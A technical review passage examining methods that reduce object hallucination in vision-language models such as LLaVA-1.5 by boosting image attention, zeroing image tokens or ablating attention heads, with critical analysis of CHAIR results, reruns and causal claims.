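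## Raising attention to the image while the model writes

If a model invents objects because it attends too little to the image, raising its attention to the image while it writes should make it invent fewer. Several groups have tried this since 2024 without further training, and CHAIR scores often fall by half, though it is harder to tell why.

### Scaling up each head's scores

Liu and colleagues call their method PAI, short for "Pay Attention to Image". At each step it takes the position that is about to produce a word and raises that position's scores for the image tokens. If $s_j$ is the score of image token $j$ in one head, before the softmax, PAI replaces it with

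$$s_j + \alpha\,|s_j|$$

The scores of the text tokens stay the same, so the softmax gives the image a larger share of the attention. The strength $\alpha$ is 0.5 for LLaVA-1.5.

Liu and colleagues argue that the original scores already point towards the right parts of the image, so PAI only needs to amplify them. That is true of positive scores, but the absolute value also raises strongly negative ones. In this invented example, $\alpha$ is 0.5:

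| Score before | Score after | Growth of the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 times |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 times |
| −2.0 | −1.0 | 2.7 times |

The patch that the head avoided gains by the same factor as the patch it preferred.

PAI raises attention to the image only from the layer where an attention sink appears on the start token, on the theory that a sink indicates surplus attention. When Liu and colleagues removed this limit, Shikra's CHAIR_S returned to its original level and LLaVA-1.5's captions mentioned fewer real objects.

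PAI also runs the model without the image and subtracts part of that prediction:

$$p = \gamma\, p(y \mid \text{image, text}) - (\gamma - 1)\, p(y \mid \text{text})$$

Suppose "fork" has a probability of 0.50 with the image and 0.60 without it, while "plate" has 0.30 and 0.10. With $\gamma$ at 1.1, the default, "fork" gets 0.49 and "plate" 0.32. With $\gamma$ at 2, "plate" overtakes "fork", 0.50 to 0.40. (The formula uses probabilities, though Liu and colleagues describe the step as subtracting logits.)

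On LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, PAI lowered CHAIR_S from 46.6% to 24.8% and CHAIR_I from 13.4% to 6.9%. The added attention probably accounted for most of the improvement, because raising $\gamma$ from 1.1 to 2 left CHAIR_S between 23.4% and 25.0%. PAI helped less with random sampling, where CHAIR_S fell from 58.2% to 43.4%.

### Heads that look at different objects

PAI treats every head separately, while Jiang and colleagues add the same amount to all the heads in a layer. They base this on LLaVA-1.5's attention maps. When the model wrote "bus" about a photograph with a bus in it, the heads attended to different details of the bus. When it wrote "people" and there were none, the heads attended to different objects. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the word's position then receives a mixture of information from several objects, which the later layers wrongly decode as something else.

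They support this with selected examples and don't count how often it happens. Li and colleagues later measured disagreement between heads over many more words.

The correction averages the absolute scores over all $H$ heads in a layer and adds a fraction of the average to every head's score for that image token:

$$s_j^{(h)} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'=1}^{H} \left|s_j^{(h')}\right|$$

The method is meant to favour patches that many heads attend to. Jiang and colleagues apply it in the layers that SVAR covers (5 to 18 in LLaVA-1.5), again with $\alpha$ at 0.5. CHAIR_S fell from 53.0% to 25.0% on LLaVA-1.5 7B, from 49.8% to 25.8% on LLaVA-1.5 13B, from 57.6% to 23.8% on Shikra and from 31.8% to 21.4% on MiniGPT-4.

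To test whether averaging over heads matters, they also ran PAI's attention step alone in the same layers. On LLaVA-1.5-7B it reached 26.6%, only eight captions in 500 behind their own method. On Shikra the gap was much larger, 45.8% against 23.8%. The Shikra results therefore give some support to the idea that heads need a common direction, but there is very little support from LLaVA-1.5, the model in which they observed the disagreement between heads.

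An average can also be misleading when one head has an extreme score. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Region-Aware Attention Recalibration*, use the median instead. Their method, SADI, changes a head's score only to the extent that the head departs from the others:

$$s_j^{(h)} + \alpha_j\, C_j\, M_j^{(h)}$$

$C_j$ is the median of the absolute scores for patch $j$. $M_j^{(h)}$ is the head's distance from that median divided by the standard deviation across heads, capped at 1. The strength $\alpha_j$ is higher for patches where the heads disagree more.

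Here is an invented case with three heads and two patches, with $\alpha_j$ at 0.8 for both:

| Head | Patch A, before | Patch B, before | Patch A, SADI | Patch B, SADI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4.8 | 2.4 |

The average absolute score is 2 for both patches, so Jiang and colleagues' correction would add 1 to every score in the table and leave each head's preference unchanged. SADI moves head 3 towards the other two heads. Head 3 still prefers patch A, and its score for A rises, but the ratio between the exponentials of its two scores falls from 55 to 11.

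Xu and colleagues report a CHAIR_S of 20.4% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They also tried subtracting from the scores of background patches, and CHAIR_S rose as they subtracted more, up to 41.4%. They attribute this to the model losing context it needs from the background.

### The same correction in different layers

Jiang and colleagues' most informative test applies one correction to four ranges of layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last column is the recall (the share of real objects that the captions mention) implied by the F1 score if precision is one minus CHAIR_I:

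| Layers corrected | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | F1 | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 15.6% | 76.7 | 70% |
| 0–4 | 31.0% | 10.4% | 77.1 | 68% |
| 5–18 | 25.0% | 6.7% | 76.1 | 64% |
| 19–26 | 53.4% | 14.3% | 77.5 | 71% |
| 27–31 | 53.4% | 15.7% | 77.2 | 71% |

Correcting the later layers had no real effect on hallucination. Jiang and colleagues conclude that it made hallucination worse, but the difference of 0.4 points is two captions in 500. The result rules out the simplest explanation, that extra attention to the image reduces hallucination wherever it is added. It also fits their account, in which the model has already collected its visual information by layer 19.

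The result for layers 0 to 4 fits that explanation less well, because correcting these five layers gave most of the improvement that correcting the next fourteen did. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with SADI. CHAIR_S was 24.6% for layers 0 to 4, 20.4% for layers 5 to 18 and 51.6% for layers 19 to 31.

A change in an early layer can affect many more later layers than a change in layer 27, which has only a few layers after it. The pattern could therefore reflect how early a change must come to alter the caption, rather than where the model's use of the image goes wrong. Adding the same amount of attention to unrelated image tokens in layers 5 to 18 would help separate these explanations.

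### Fewer inventions and fewer real objects

The correction has a narrow useful range. Jiang and colleagues varied its strength on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Strength $\alpha$ | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | F1 | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.0% | 15.6% | 76.7 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 41.8% | 12.2% | 77.9 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 41.6% | 11.5% | 78.1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 25.0% | 6.7% | 76.1 | 64% |
| 0.6 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 49.3 | 33% |
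| 0.7 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 36.8 | 23% |

At 0.6 the captions contain almost no invented objects because they mention few objects at all, yet this setting would rank best on CHAIR alone. The rows for 0.3 and 0.4 are the best evidence that the correction does more than make the model name fewer objects, since CHAIR_S falls by 11 points while recall stays at about 70%. The other 17 points of the improvement come between 0.4 and 0.5, where recall also drops.

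Xu and colleagues' subtraction experiment gives a similar figure. At the strongest subtraction, implied recall returned to 70% and CHAIR_S was 41.4%. So when compared at the unmodified model's recall, two versions of the method each lower CHAIR_S by about 11 or 12 points, not 28 or 33.

PAI's output also deteriorates abruptly as its strength increases. In Liu and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_S was 42.4% at a strength of 0.4, 24.6% at 0.5 and 7.8% at 0.6, where F1 fell to 62.6. They stopped the experiment at 0.7 because the responses became unbalanced. Xu and colleagues describe an "over-correction cliff" in SADI too, and recommend settings at its edge.

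Very strong corrections seem to damage the text as well as make it sparser. On LLaVA-1.5-13B at a strength of 0.7, only 2.4% of captions contained an invented object, yet 26.3% of all object mentions were invented. The most likely explanation is that a few captions repeated an invented object many times.

Milder signs appear at the recommended strengths. One of Jiang and colleagues' corrected captions states twice in five sentences that the living room is decorated with a variety of furniture and artwork. A PAI caption of a train with graffiti is longer than the original (102 words against 85), but it repeats four times that the train is parked and omits the person and the bench mentioned in the original. Repetition like this can lower CHAIR without shortening the caption.

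### Progressive reinforcement of selected tokens

Jung and colleagues investigated why recall fell. They recorded LLaVA-1.5's attention over the image for the first 100 tokens of 3,000 captions, rescaled it to sum to 1, and measured how much the pattern differed from token to token. With PAI's attention rule, the pattern changed much less, so the model kept attending to the same places. The rule also raised attention to sinks among the image tokens relative to the other image tokens. A language model rated the sentences within each caption as more alike with the rule, which fits the repetition in the printed examples.

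Their own method, SPARC, reinforces only the image tokens whose attention has just jumped. Let $a_{i,j}$ be the weight on image token $j$ at step $i$, averaged over the heads of one layer (layer 20 in LLaVA-1.5), and let $\tilde a_{i-1,j}$ be a running average of the earlier weights. The score is the relative increase:

$$r_{i,j} = \frac{a_{i,j} - \tilde a_{i-1,j}}{\tilde a_{i-1,j}}$$

SPARC selects an image token when the relative increase in its attention weight over its recent average exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 1.5 for LLaVA-1.5, so the weight must be more than 2.5 times its recent average. SPARC does not select sinks that always draw heavy attention, because their weights hardly change. Each selection multiplies the token's value vector by 1.1 in all layers for the rest of the caption. After ten selections, the token contributes 2.6 times as much as it would without the scaling,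 which is meant to offset the decline in attention to the image as the caption grows.

SPARC strengthens what some image tokens add to the attention head's output without changing the softmax, so it doesn't directly take attention from the text.

Jung and colleagues compared the methods on five random samples of 500 COCO images:

| Method on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Precision | Recall | F1 | CHAIR_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
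| None | 84.7% | 79.5% | 82.0 | 54.0% |
| PAI | 90.6% | 72.4% | 80.5 | 34.9% |
| SPARC | 87.7% | 80.0% | 83.7 | 51.5% |

PAI gained six points of precision but lost seven of recall. SPARC gained three points of precision without losing recall, but almost as many captions as before contained an invented object. By these figures, it removed roughly a fifth of the invented objects, probably often from captions that had more than one. Jung and colleagues note that SPARC's reinforcement builds up over the caption, so it does little about errors near the start.

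In another test, GPT-4o scored captions against detailed reference descriptions of 400 images. SPARC raised the score from 56.4 to 61.5, while PAI reached only 56.9. Reinforcing all image tokens a little at every step, instead of selecting some, gave a score of 59.1, about half of SPARC's gain. On the newer Qwen2-VL-7B, the full method added only 1.4 points to a score of 78.3.

### Reruns of the same method

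Published results for PAI on LLaVA-1.5-7B differ by ten points:

| Tested by | CHAIR_S without PAI | CHAIR_S with PAI |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 46.6% | 24.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 53.0% | 24.2% |
| Jung and colleagues | 54.0% | 34.9% |
| *HaloProbe* | 51.6% | 34.5% |

All four used greedy decoding or a comparable standard set-up, COCO photographs and a limit of 512 tokens where they state one. The split between them matches a difference in their prompts. Liu and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues asked the model to "help me describe the image in detail", whereas the other two asked it to "describe this image in detail". A change that small would not normally matter, but PAI's default strength for this model is on the steepest part of the curve, where moving from 0.4 to 0.5 changes CHAIR_S by 18 points. Small changes to the attention scores, including those caused by differences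 in code, could have a large effect there.

The disagreement is wider on Shikra. PAI lowered CHAIR_S from 57.6% to 38.6% in Jiang and colleagues' test but only from 53.0% to 49.9% in *HaloProbe*. OPERA, which penalises stripes of attention in the caption, had a CHAIR_S of 45.6% in Jiang and colleagues' comparison but 55.7% in Jung and colleagues', where it did slightly worse than the unmodified model.

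Some tables mix new measurements with previously published ones. *HaloProbe* lists its own rerun of PAI (34.5%) next to the 25.0% that Jiang and colleagues published for their correction, which makes the correction look far better than PAI. In Jiang and colleagues' test, PAI was ahead by 0.8 points. Every baseline figure in Xu and colleagues' main comparison matches Jiang and colleagues' to the last digit, so Xu and colleagues probably didn't rerun the baselines.

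### Whether the remedy identifies the fault

If adding attention to the image reduces hallucinations, that doesn't show the model was attending to it too little. Suppose a model gives the image 12% of its attention both when it writes "broccoli", which is in the picture, and when it writes "fork", which isn't and comes from the language prior. Doubling the image's share might still stop it from writing "fork", because the visual evidence would then outweigh the prior. This matters because *HaloProbe* compared real and hallucinated objects at matched positions and found almost no difference in average attention to the image.

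Shorter captions could produce some of the same improvement. In all six examples that Jiang and colleagues print for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the corrected caption is shorter than the original, in one case 48 words against 98. They don't report average lengths, but they do report results at several token limits, and these allow a revealing comparison:

| Captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
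| Greedy, cut off at 64 tokens | 23.8% | 8.0% | 74.7 |
| Greedy with correction, up to 512 tokens | 25.0% | 6.7% | 76.1 |
| Greedy with correction, cut off at 64 tokens | 18.2% | 5.4% | 73.9 |
| Beam search, cut off at 64 tokens | 17.6% | 6.0% | 75.1 |

Stopping the unmodified model early gives nearly the same CHAIR_S as the correction. At the 64-token limit, the correction still improves on greedy decoding, but by 5.6 points instead of 28, and beam search performs as well without any change to attention. A token limit is only a rough control for length, and Liu and colleagues, Jung and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues do not compare captions of equal length in their main experiments.

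They don't match recall by design either. The strength sweep allows an approximate comparison at similar recall, which suggests that a real but much smaller benefit remains. Results from SPARC, the only method that kept recall level, also suggest this.

The changes might also work by pushing the model outside its normal range of operation, which is *HaloProbe*'s argument against all such methods. A head may serve several functions, and forcing many heads towards the image can damage the functions that keep the text fluent and varied. The model may then mention fewer background objects without seeing the picture any better. Zohrabi and colleagues also halved CHAIR_S on LLaVA-1.5 by selecting among captions written by the unmodified model, so a low hallucination rate doesn't require changing attention.

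Adding attention to randomly chosen image tokens would most directly test whether these methods help by directing the model to the relevant part of the picture. If random tokens worked as well as the selected ones, the benefit could not come from where the attention goes. None of the methods' main experiments includes this control. In the closest test, Liu and colleagues added a constant of 1.0 to the scores of all image tokens, following an earlier method called Prompt Highlighter. This multiplies each image token's weight before normalization by 2.7, which would raise the image's share of attention from 12% to 27%, for example, without changing how that attention is distributed over the picture within that step.

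This uniform boost raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_S from 46.2% to 52.8%, while PAI lowered it to 23.4%. On the 13-billion-parameter version, the uniform boost raised it from 44.0% to 46.6%. The two methods may not have increased the image's share of attention by the same amount, and the uniform boost may have affected layers that PAI leaves alone. Still, the result counts against the idea that more total attention to the image is enough to reduce hallucination, because the models attended more to the image and invented slightly more objects.

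## Removing image tokens and switching off attention heads

Boosting attention to the image changes many things in a caption at once, so a fall in the hallucination rate is weak evidence of what caused the hallucinations. Deleting a few image tokens or switching off an attention head gives stronger evidence. If the model then stops mentioning a nonexistent fork, the mention depended on those tokens or that head. It may not have depended on the attention weights, though, because either intervention removes everything the tokens or head contribute.

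### Three claims about cause

The statement that attention causes hallucination can mean different things, and each version predicts something different about removal:

| Claim | Why the model writes "fork" | What a removal test should show |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage | It attends too little to the image as a whole | Blocking attention to the image adds invented objects |
| Misplaced attention | It attends to a misleading patch or to its own earlier word "plate" | Removing that patch, or the link to that word, removes the fork |
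| By-product | Another part of the model has already settled on "fork", and the attention pattern follows from that | Changing the attention weights leaves the fork in place |

The blank-image test on LLaVA-1.5 fits the by-product claim best, since image attention still separated real from invented objects when the image showed nothing.

The by-product claim has a history in research on text-only models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks that used an attention layer for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. For a given input, they could often find very different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction. The models' original weights also agreed only weakly with other measures of which words mattered, such as how much the prediction changed when they left a word out.

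Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each input, when a real model has to compute its weights with one set of parameters. They trained whole adversarial models to make similar predictions with different attention, then gave both the original and adversarial weights to a simpler network that couldn't relate the words to each other. The original weights helped that network more, so they carried information about which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can be one explanation of an output without being the only one.

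Both papers studied far simpler models than LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 1,024 heads. With so many heads, a weight may make no difference because another head brings in the same information. But the method still applies. To find out whether a weight matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes.

### Zeroing the most attended patches

Che and colleagues tested whether an invented object depends on particular image patches. In their main example, LLaVA describes a fruit stand and mentions apples and oranges that aren't there. They took the 14 image tokens that "apple" and "orange" attended to most and replaced them with vectors of zeros. The new caption left out the apples and oranges and now mentioned the kiwis, which were real. Zeroing only three of these tokens had the same effect. The three lay on a papaya, and the logit lens decoded them as "apple" and "orange".

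The EAZY method uses attention from layer 15 of LLaVA-1.5, counting from 1. On 500 COCO images, object words put the largest share of their image attention inside the object's bounding box at that layer. The share was above 55% from layer 10 to layer 25. Part of this comes from the size of the boxes, since a box covering half the image would contain half the attention even if attention were spread uniformly.

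To see how often the effect occurs, Che and colleagues collected 200 COCO images that consistently led LLaVA to invent objects. Human annotators marked 284 invented and 333 real objects in the captions. Zeroing the five most attended tokens for each invented object removed 74% of these objects, and 68% of the new captions had none of their original kind of error left. The 74% is close to the result of Wang and colleagues' test, where covering regions of the photograph removed about two thirds of the invented objects.

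When Che and colleagues zeroed the eight most attended tokens for each object, about 80% of the invented objects disappeared, compared with about 10% of the real ones. Zeroing a few tokens therefore does not make every object disappear. But a real bus may cover 100 patches, so 92 remain after the deletion, whereas an apple that the model sees in a papaya may depend on three. The real objects that did disappear tended to be small or at the edge of the picture, which suggests that the number of supporting patches matters. A fairer comparison would use real objects as small as the misread regions.

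Like Wang and colleagues' masking test, their experiments lack a run that zeroes the same number of tokens elsewhere in the picture. The closest thing to a control varies what replaces the top five tokens:

| Replacement | Invented objects removed |
|---|---|
| Zeros | 74.2% |
| The average of all image tokens | 66.7% |
| A random image token | 63.3% |
| A neighbouring image token | 61.3% |

Replacing a token with a neighbouring one still removed 61% of the invented objects, even though the neighbour often shows the same surface, such as another part of the papaya, and should often be just as misleading. Either the misleading information sits in very specific tokens, or a good part of the effect comes simply from disturbing the input.

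#### Detection and captions

EAZY uses the difference between real and invented objects to detect the invented ones. It captions the photograph, zeroes the image tokens that receive the most attention for each object in the caption, and captions the photograph again. It treats any object missing from the second caption as invented. It then zeroes only the tokens for those objects and writes the final caption.

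On the 200 images, the detector was 78.8% accurate, compared with 62.6% for Internal Confidence. Calling every object real would have been 54% accurate. The published precision and recall imply that the detector caught about 73% of the invented objects and wrongly flagged about 17% of the real ones. Its accuracy was lower on Shikra (69.0%) and LLaVA-NeXT (71.9%).

On 500 ordinary COCO images, hallucination fell in all three models:

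| Model | Tokens zeroed, on average | CHAIR_S before | CHAIR_S after | CHAIR_I before | CHAIR_I after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9 of 576 | 49.6% | 38.8% | 14.4% | 11.4% |
| Shikra | 5 of 256 | 55.8% | 26.6% | 15.4% | 8.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 41 of 2,880 | 32.8% | 26.8% | 9.1% | 8.3% |

On LLaVA-1.5, the share of object mentions that were hallucinated fell by only about a fifth, far less than the 74% removal on the selected images. For those images, human annotators had identified which objects were hallucinated. On ordinary images the program has to predict this, and a rewritten caption can contain new hallucinations. The comparison doesn't include how many real objects the captions lost.

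Blanking the patches in the photograph worked as well as zeroing the image tokens, with a CHAIR_S of 39.0%. The misleading content therefore seems to come from the picture rather than from the network that connects the vision encoder to the language model.

These results support one form of the misplaced-attention claim, that some hallucinated objects depend on a few patches the model misreads. They are hard to reconcile with a general shortage of visual information, because deleting part of the image reduced the errors even though it can't give the model more of that information. They don't show that the attention weights caused the errors, because the weights were used only to find the tokens, and zeroing a token removes its content for every head in every layer. The model could have mistaken the papaya for an apple in an early layer because of its colour, and the attention in layer 15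 could merely point back to the source of that mistake.

#### How many errors come from the image

Che and colleagues estimate that "visual bias" accounts for 80% of invented objects and the language prior for 8.6%. When they added heavy random noise to the photographs, only 20% of the invented objects remained, so they attributed the other 80% to the image. EAZY couldn't remove 43% of the remaining 20%, which gives the 8.6%.

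The estimate probably understates the role of the language prior, because noise changes the whole caption, not just the doubtful word. If a model invents a fork because it has just written "a plate of broccoli", noise that hides the plate also removes the phrase that prompted "fork". The method would class that error as visual, although the text caused it. Liu and colleagues' test of text inertia avoids this problem because it keeps the preceding caption.

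### Blocking attention to the image

The most direct test of the shortage claim is to block all attention from the generated words to the image tokens, which *Intervene-All-Paths* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) did in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Information from the image could still reach the generated words indirectly, because the tokens of the user's request come after the image and could still attend to it.

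| | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Accuracy on POPE (random objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal attention | 52.2% | 14.6% | 85.1% |
| No direct attention to the image | 62.4% | 32.4% | 83.2% |

In captions, the share of hallucinated objects more than doubled, which shows that too little attention to the image can cause hallucination. Two thirds of the objects were still real, so the request's tokens carry much information about the scene. The model barely relied on direct attention to the image for POPE's yes-or-no questions, where the request already names the object and the name's tokens can attend to the image.

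CHAIR_S rose much less than CHAIR_I. If errors are independent, the scores fit captions with about 4.7 object mentions in the first row and about 2.5 in the second, so the model probably mentioned fewer objects when it couldn't attend to the image.

Blocking cuts the image's share of attention from its usual level to zero, whereas real and invented objects differ by only about three percentage points on average. A drop that small might have no effect, so the result of this test may not apply to ordinary hallucination. Reducing the image's share in steps, at a fixed position in the caption, would show where errors begin to rise.

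### Finding the heads that favour invented words

Instead of removing part of the input, other groups remove parts of the model. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B caption 1,500 COCO training images. They then set the output of one component at a time to zero and recorded how far the probability of each object word fell. Let $\Delta P_h(y)$ be the fall for word $y$ when head $h$ is off. The score of a head is

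$$I_h = \text{mean of } \Delta P_h \text{ over invented objects} - \text{mean of } \Delta P_h \text{ over real objects}$$

A head's score is its effect on invented objects minus its effect on real ones. If switching off a head lowers the probability of both by 0.02, the head supports naming objects in general and scores zero. If switching it off lowers the probability of invented objects by 0.008 and of real objects by 0.001, it scores 0.007. Yang and colleagues report that choosing heads by their effect on invented words alone works poorly.

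They call the 20 highest-scoring heads "hallucination heads". Both these and the 20 lowest-scoring heads lie mostly in the middle and later layers. The highest-scoring heads gave text 4.75 times as much attention as the image, compared with 1.35 times for the lowest-scoring heads.

Yang and colleagues then changed the attention weights inside the heads while the model wrote. Scaling down the weights on text in the selected heads lowered the hallucination rate, but doing so in random heads did not. Scaling up the weights on the image by as much as 3.5 times had no effect, even though that factor would have brought the image's total weight in an average selected head close to the text's. A shortage of image attention in these heads therefore doesn't seem to be the problem. Their explanation is that the text tokens' vectors contain directions that the image tokens' vectors can't reproduce, so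 extra weight on the image can't cancel what the text contributes.

The decoding method AD-HH sets a selected head's weights on text to zero whenever they add up to more than 0.4. Its effect on captions is the best evidence here for the other form of misplaced attention, where the model follows its own earlier words. The effect also counts against attention being a pure by-product, since changing the weights would then leave the captions unchanged. The comparison with random heads shows that disturbing any 20 heads isn't enough to produce the effect. But an average selected head gives text more than four fifths of the attention it divides between text and image. Removing that share nearly switches the head off, so the test can't separate the harm done by attending to text from the harm done by the head's output as a whole.

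Qian and colleagues choose heads using two scores that need no ablation, so one pass through the model is enough to score all 1,024 heads. For text, they add a head's output to the vector entering its layer, apply the output layer to the vector before and after the addition, and compare the word's log probabilities. If the probability of "fork" rises from 2% to 4%, the head has raised its log probability by 0.69. A head that raises the log probability of hallucinated words more than that of correct ones promotes hallucination. Unlike ablation, this score doesn't include the head's effect through later layers.

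For attention to the image, the method rewards heads that attend to the correct region when an object is present and to little of the image when it is absent. It uses only the first mention of each object, which controls for repetition but not for position in the caption. It then doubles the output of the good heads and sets the output of the bad heads to zero.

*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* combines the two approaches. It ranks heads by how far their image attention drops around invented words, then ablates the candidates and selects 32 whose removal makes those words less likely. It trains a small add-on for these heads and adjusts the heads as the model generates text.

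### Whether the same heads matter for new images

Heads chosen by their effect on one set of captions could be specific to those captions. The 20 heads that Yang and colleagues found on COCO's training images also worked on 500 of its validation images. On Nocaps, which includes objects that COCO lacks, AD-HH lowered LLaVA's CHAIR_S from 43.2% to 35.6%, a relative reduction of 18%. The reduction on COCO was 43%, so some of the benefit is specific to COCO.

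Qian and colleagues chose heads using new images, keeping only the question format the same as in the test. They ranked all the heads by the text score on several datasets and compared the rankings. The correlation was 0.84 between two sets of yes-or-no questions on different image collections, but 0.12 between yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions on the same images. The heads therefore carry over between pictures but not between kinds of task, and a "hallucination head" may be one that handles a particular format of answer. Consistent with this, AD-HH, which uses heads found on captions, came within 0.1 points of the unmodified model's accuracy on POPE.

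Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, also found 20 heads by ablation but don't state which images they used. Their method, AIR, multiplies the heads' weights on text by 0.1 and on the image by 3.5, and then evens out the distribution. These are the published results of the four methods, all on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Study | Heads changed | CHAIR_S before | CHAIR_S after | CHAIR_I before | CHAIR_I after |
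|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (AD-HH) | 20 | 51.8% | 29.6% | 13.3% | 8.0% |
| Qian and colleagues (AllPath) | up to 130 | 52.2% | 26.6% | 14.6% | 7.2% |
| Sun and colleagues (AIR) | 20 | 51.8% | 28.8% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| *Targeting the Attention Heads* | 32 | 37.0% | 23.0% | 15.6% | 9.6% |

Very different changes to between 2% and 13% of the heads give similar improvements. In at least one case, *Targeting the Attention Heads*, the captions also mentioned fewer of the real objects, down from 78% to 70%. This trade-off isn't inevitable, as Sun and colleagues report that AIR raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 score from 0.83 to 0.86.

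Findings on the side effects of AD-HH conflict. On MM-Vet, a test of general abilities such as reading text and doing arithmetic, Yang and colleagues found that AD-HH raised LLaVA's score from 31.4 to 34.3. When Sun and colleagues repeated the test, the score fell from 27.6 to 23.5. They used a threshold of 0.5 instead of the original 0.4, but a higher threshold makes the method intervene less often, which should do less damage.

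AIR also works on newer models, but less well. CHAIR_S fell from 38.0% to 29.3% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 32.9% to 25.1% on InternVL3.5-8B, and only from 25.7% to 23.2% on a LLaVA-NeXT model with 34 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-VL, CHAIR_I barely changed, from 9.4% to 8.8%. If errors are independent, these figures are consistent with captions going from about 4.8 object mentions to 3.8, so much of the gain on this model may come from mentioning fewer objects.

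### A "causal correlation"

Sun and colleagues write in their abstract that attention imbalance has a "strong causal correlation" with object hallucination. Their experiments provide evidence of correlation for one thing and of causation for another.

The causal evidence concerns heads. Their measure starts from the same difference as the score that Yang and colleagues use and divides it by the spread of the effect:

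$$E_h = \frac{I_h}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{invented}} + \sigma^2_{\text{real}}}}$$

The variances describe how much $\Delta P_h$ varies from word to word in each group. Here are two invented heads:

| | $I_h$ | Spread, invented | Spread, real | $E_h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.080 | 0.2 |
| Head B | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.5 |

Head B ranks higher because its smaller effect is more consistent. Sun and colleagues label the 20 lowest-ranked heads "insensitive", meaning that removing them changes little. But the lowest values should be negative, and a negative value means that a head supports real objects more than invented ones. The comparison is therefore between heads that favour invented objects and heads that favour real ones.

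The evidence about imbalance is a correlation across those heads. The sensitive group gave text 5.1 times as much attention as the image, the insensitive group 1.5 times, and the average head 2.4 times. The sensitive heads were also more similar than the insensitive ones to the heads of Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA. Sun and colleagues gave both models the same caption, with a placeholder for the image in Vicuna's input, and compared how the caption's words attended to each other. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns, was 0.81 for the sensitive heads and 0.69 for the insensitive ones. Yang and colleagues found 0.84 for the top hallucination head and 0.63 for the top non-hallucination head. When they repeated LLaVA's training, attention changed more slowly in the top three hallucination heads than in the top three non-hallucination heads.

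This makes it plausible that the heads carry the language prior into the vision-language model. Resemblance alone can't show this, since a head that handles grammar would probably also change little when the model is trained on images. Comparing the sensitive heads with other text-heavy heads would help test the explanation.

A second kind of imbalance occurs when a single token, such as a line break, draws more attention than its information justifies. Sun and colleagues report that the model typically produces one of these within the 15 tokens before an invented object. Like the ten-token count in *OPERA*, this needs a comparison with how often such tokens precede real objects. As printed, the definition measures a token's information about the next word given all the tokens so far, including the token itself, so the result is always zero. The cut-off is one standard deviation above the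 average of the captions' highest values. If those values follow a bell curve, only about one caption in six contains such a token, yet about half of LLaVA's captions contain an invented object.

The intervention comes closest to testing whether imbalance is a cause of hallucination. Reweighting text and image without the smoothing step lowered CHAIR_S from 51.8% to 32.1%. The smoothing step alone, which addresses the single tokens, lowered it only to 48.6%. But the best reweighting setting replaces one imbalance with the opposite one. Sun and colleagues define a ratio of 1 as balanced, and for an average sensitive head this setting changes the ratio from 5.1:1 in favour of text to nearly 7:1 in favour of the image. They also find that hallucinations keep falling as the text factor gets smaller. Both results fit the simpler idea that these heads cause hallucinations by copying from text,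 and that weakening their text input helps.

They picked the heads for their effect on invented words, so any change that weakens those heads should make the words less likely, whether or not the ratio of text attention to image attention matters. They don't rerun the method on random heads. To support their phrase, they would have to choose heads by imbalance alone, ignoring the effects of ablation, and bring the ratio in those heads to 1.
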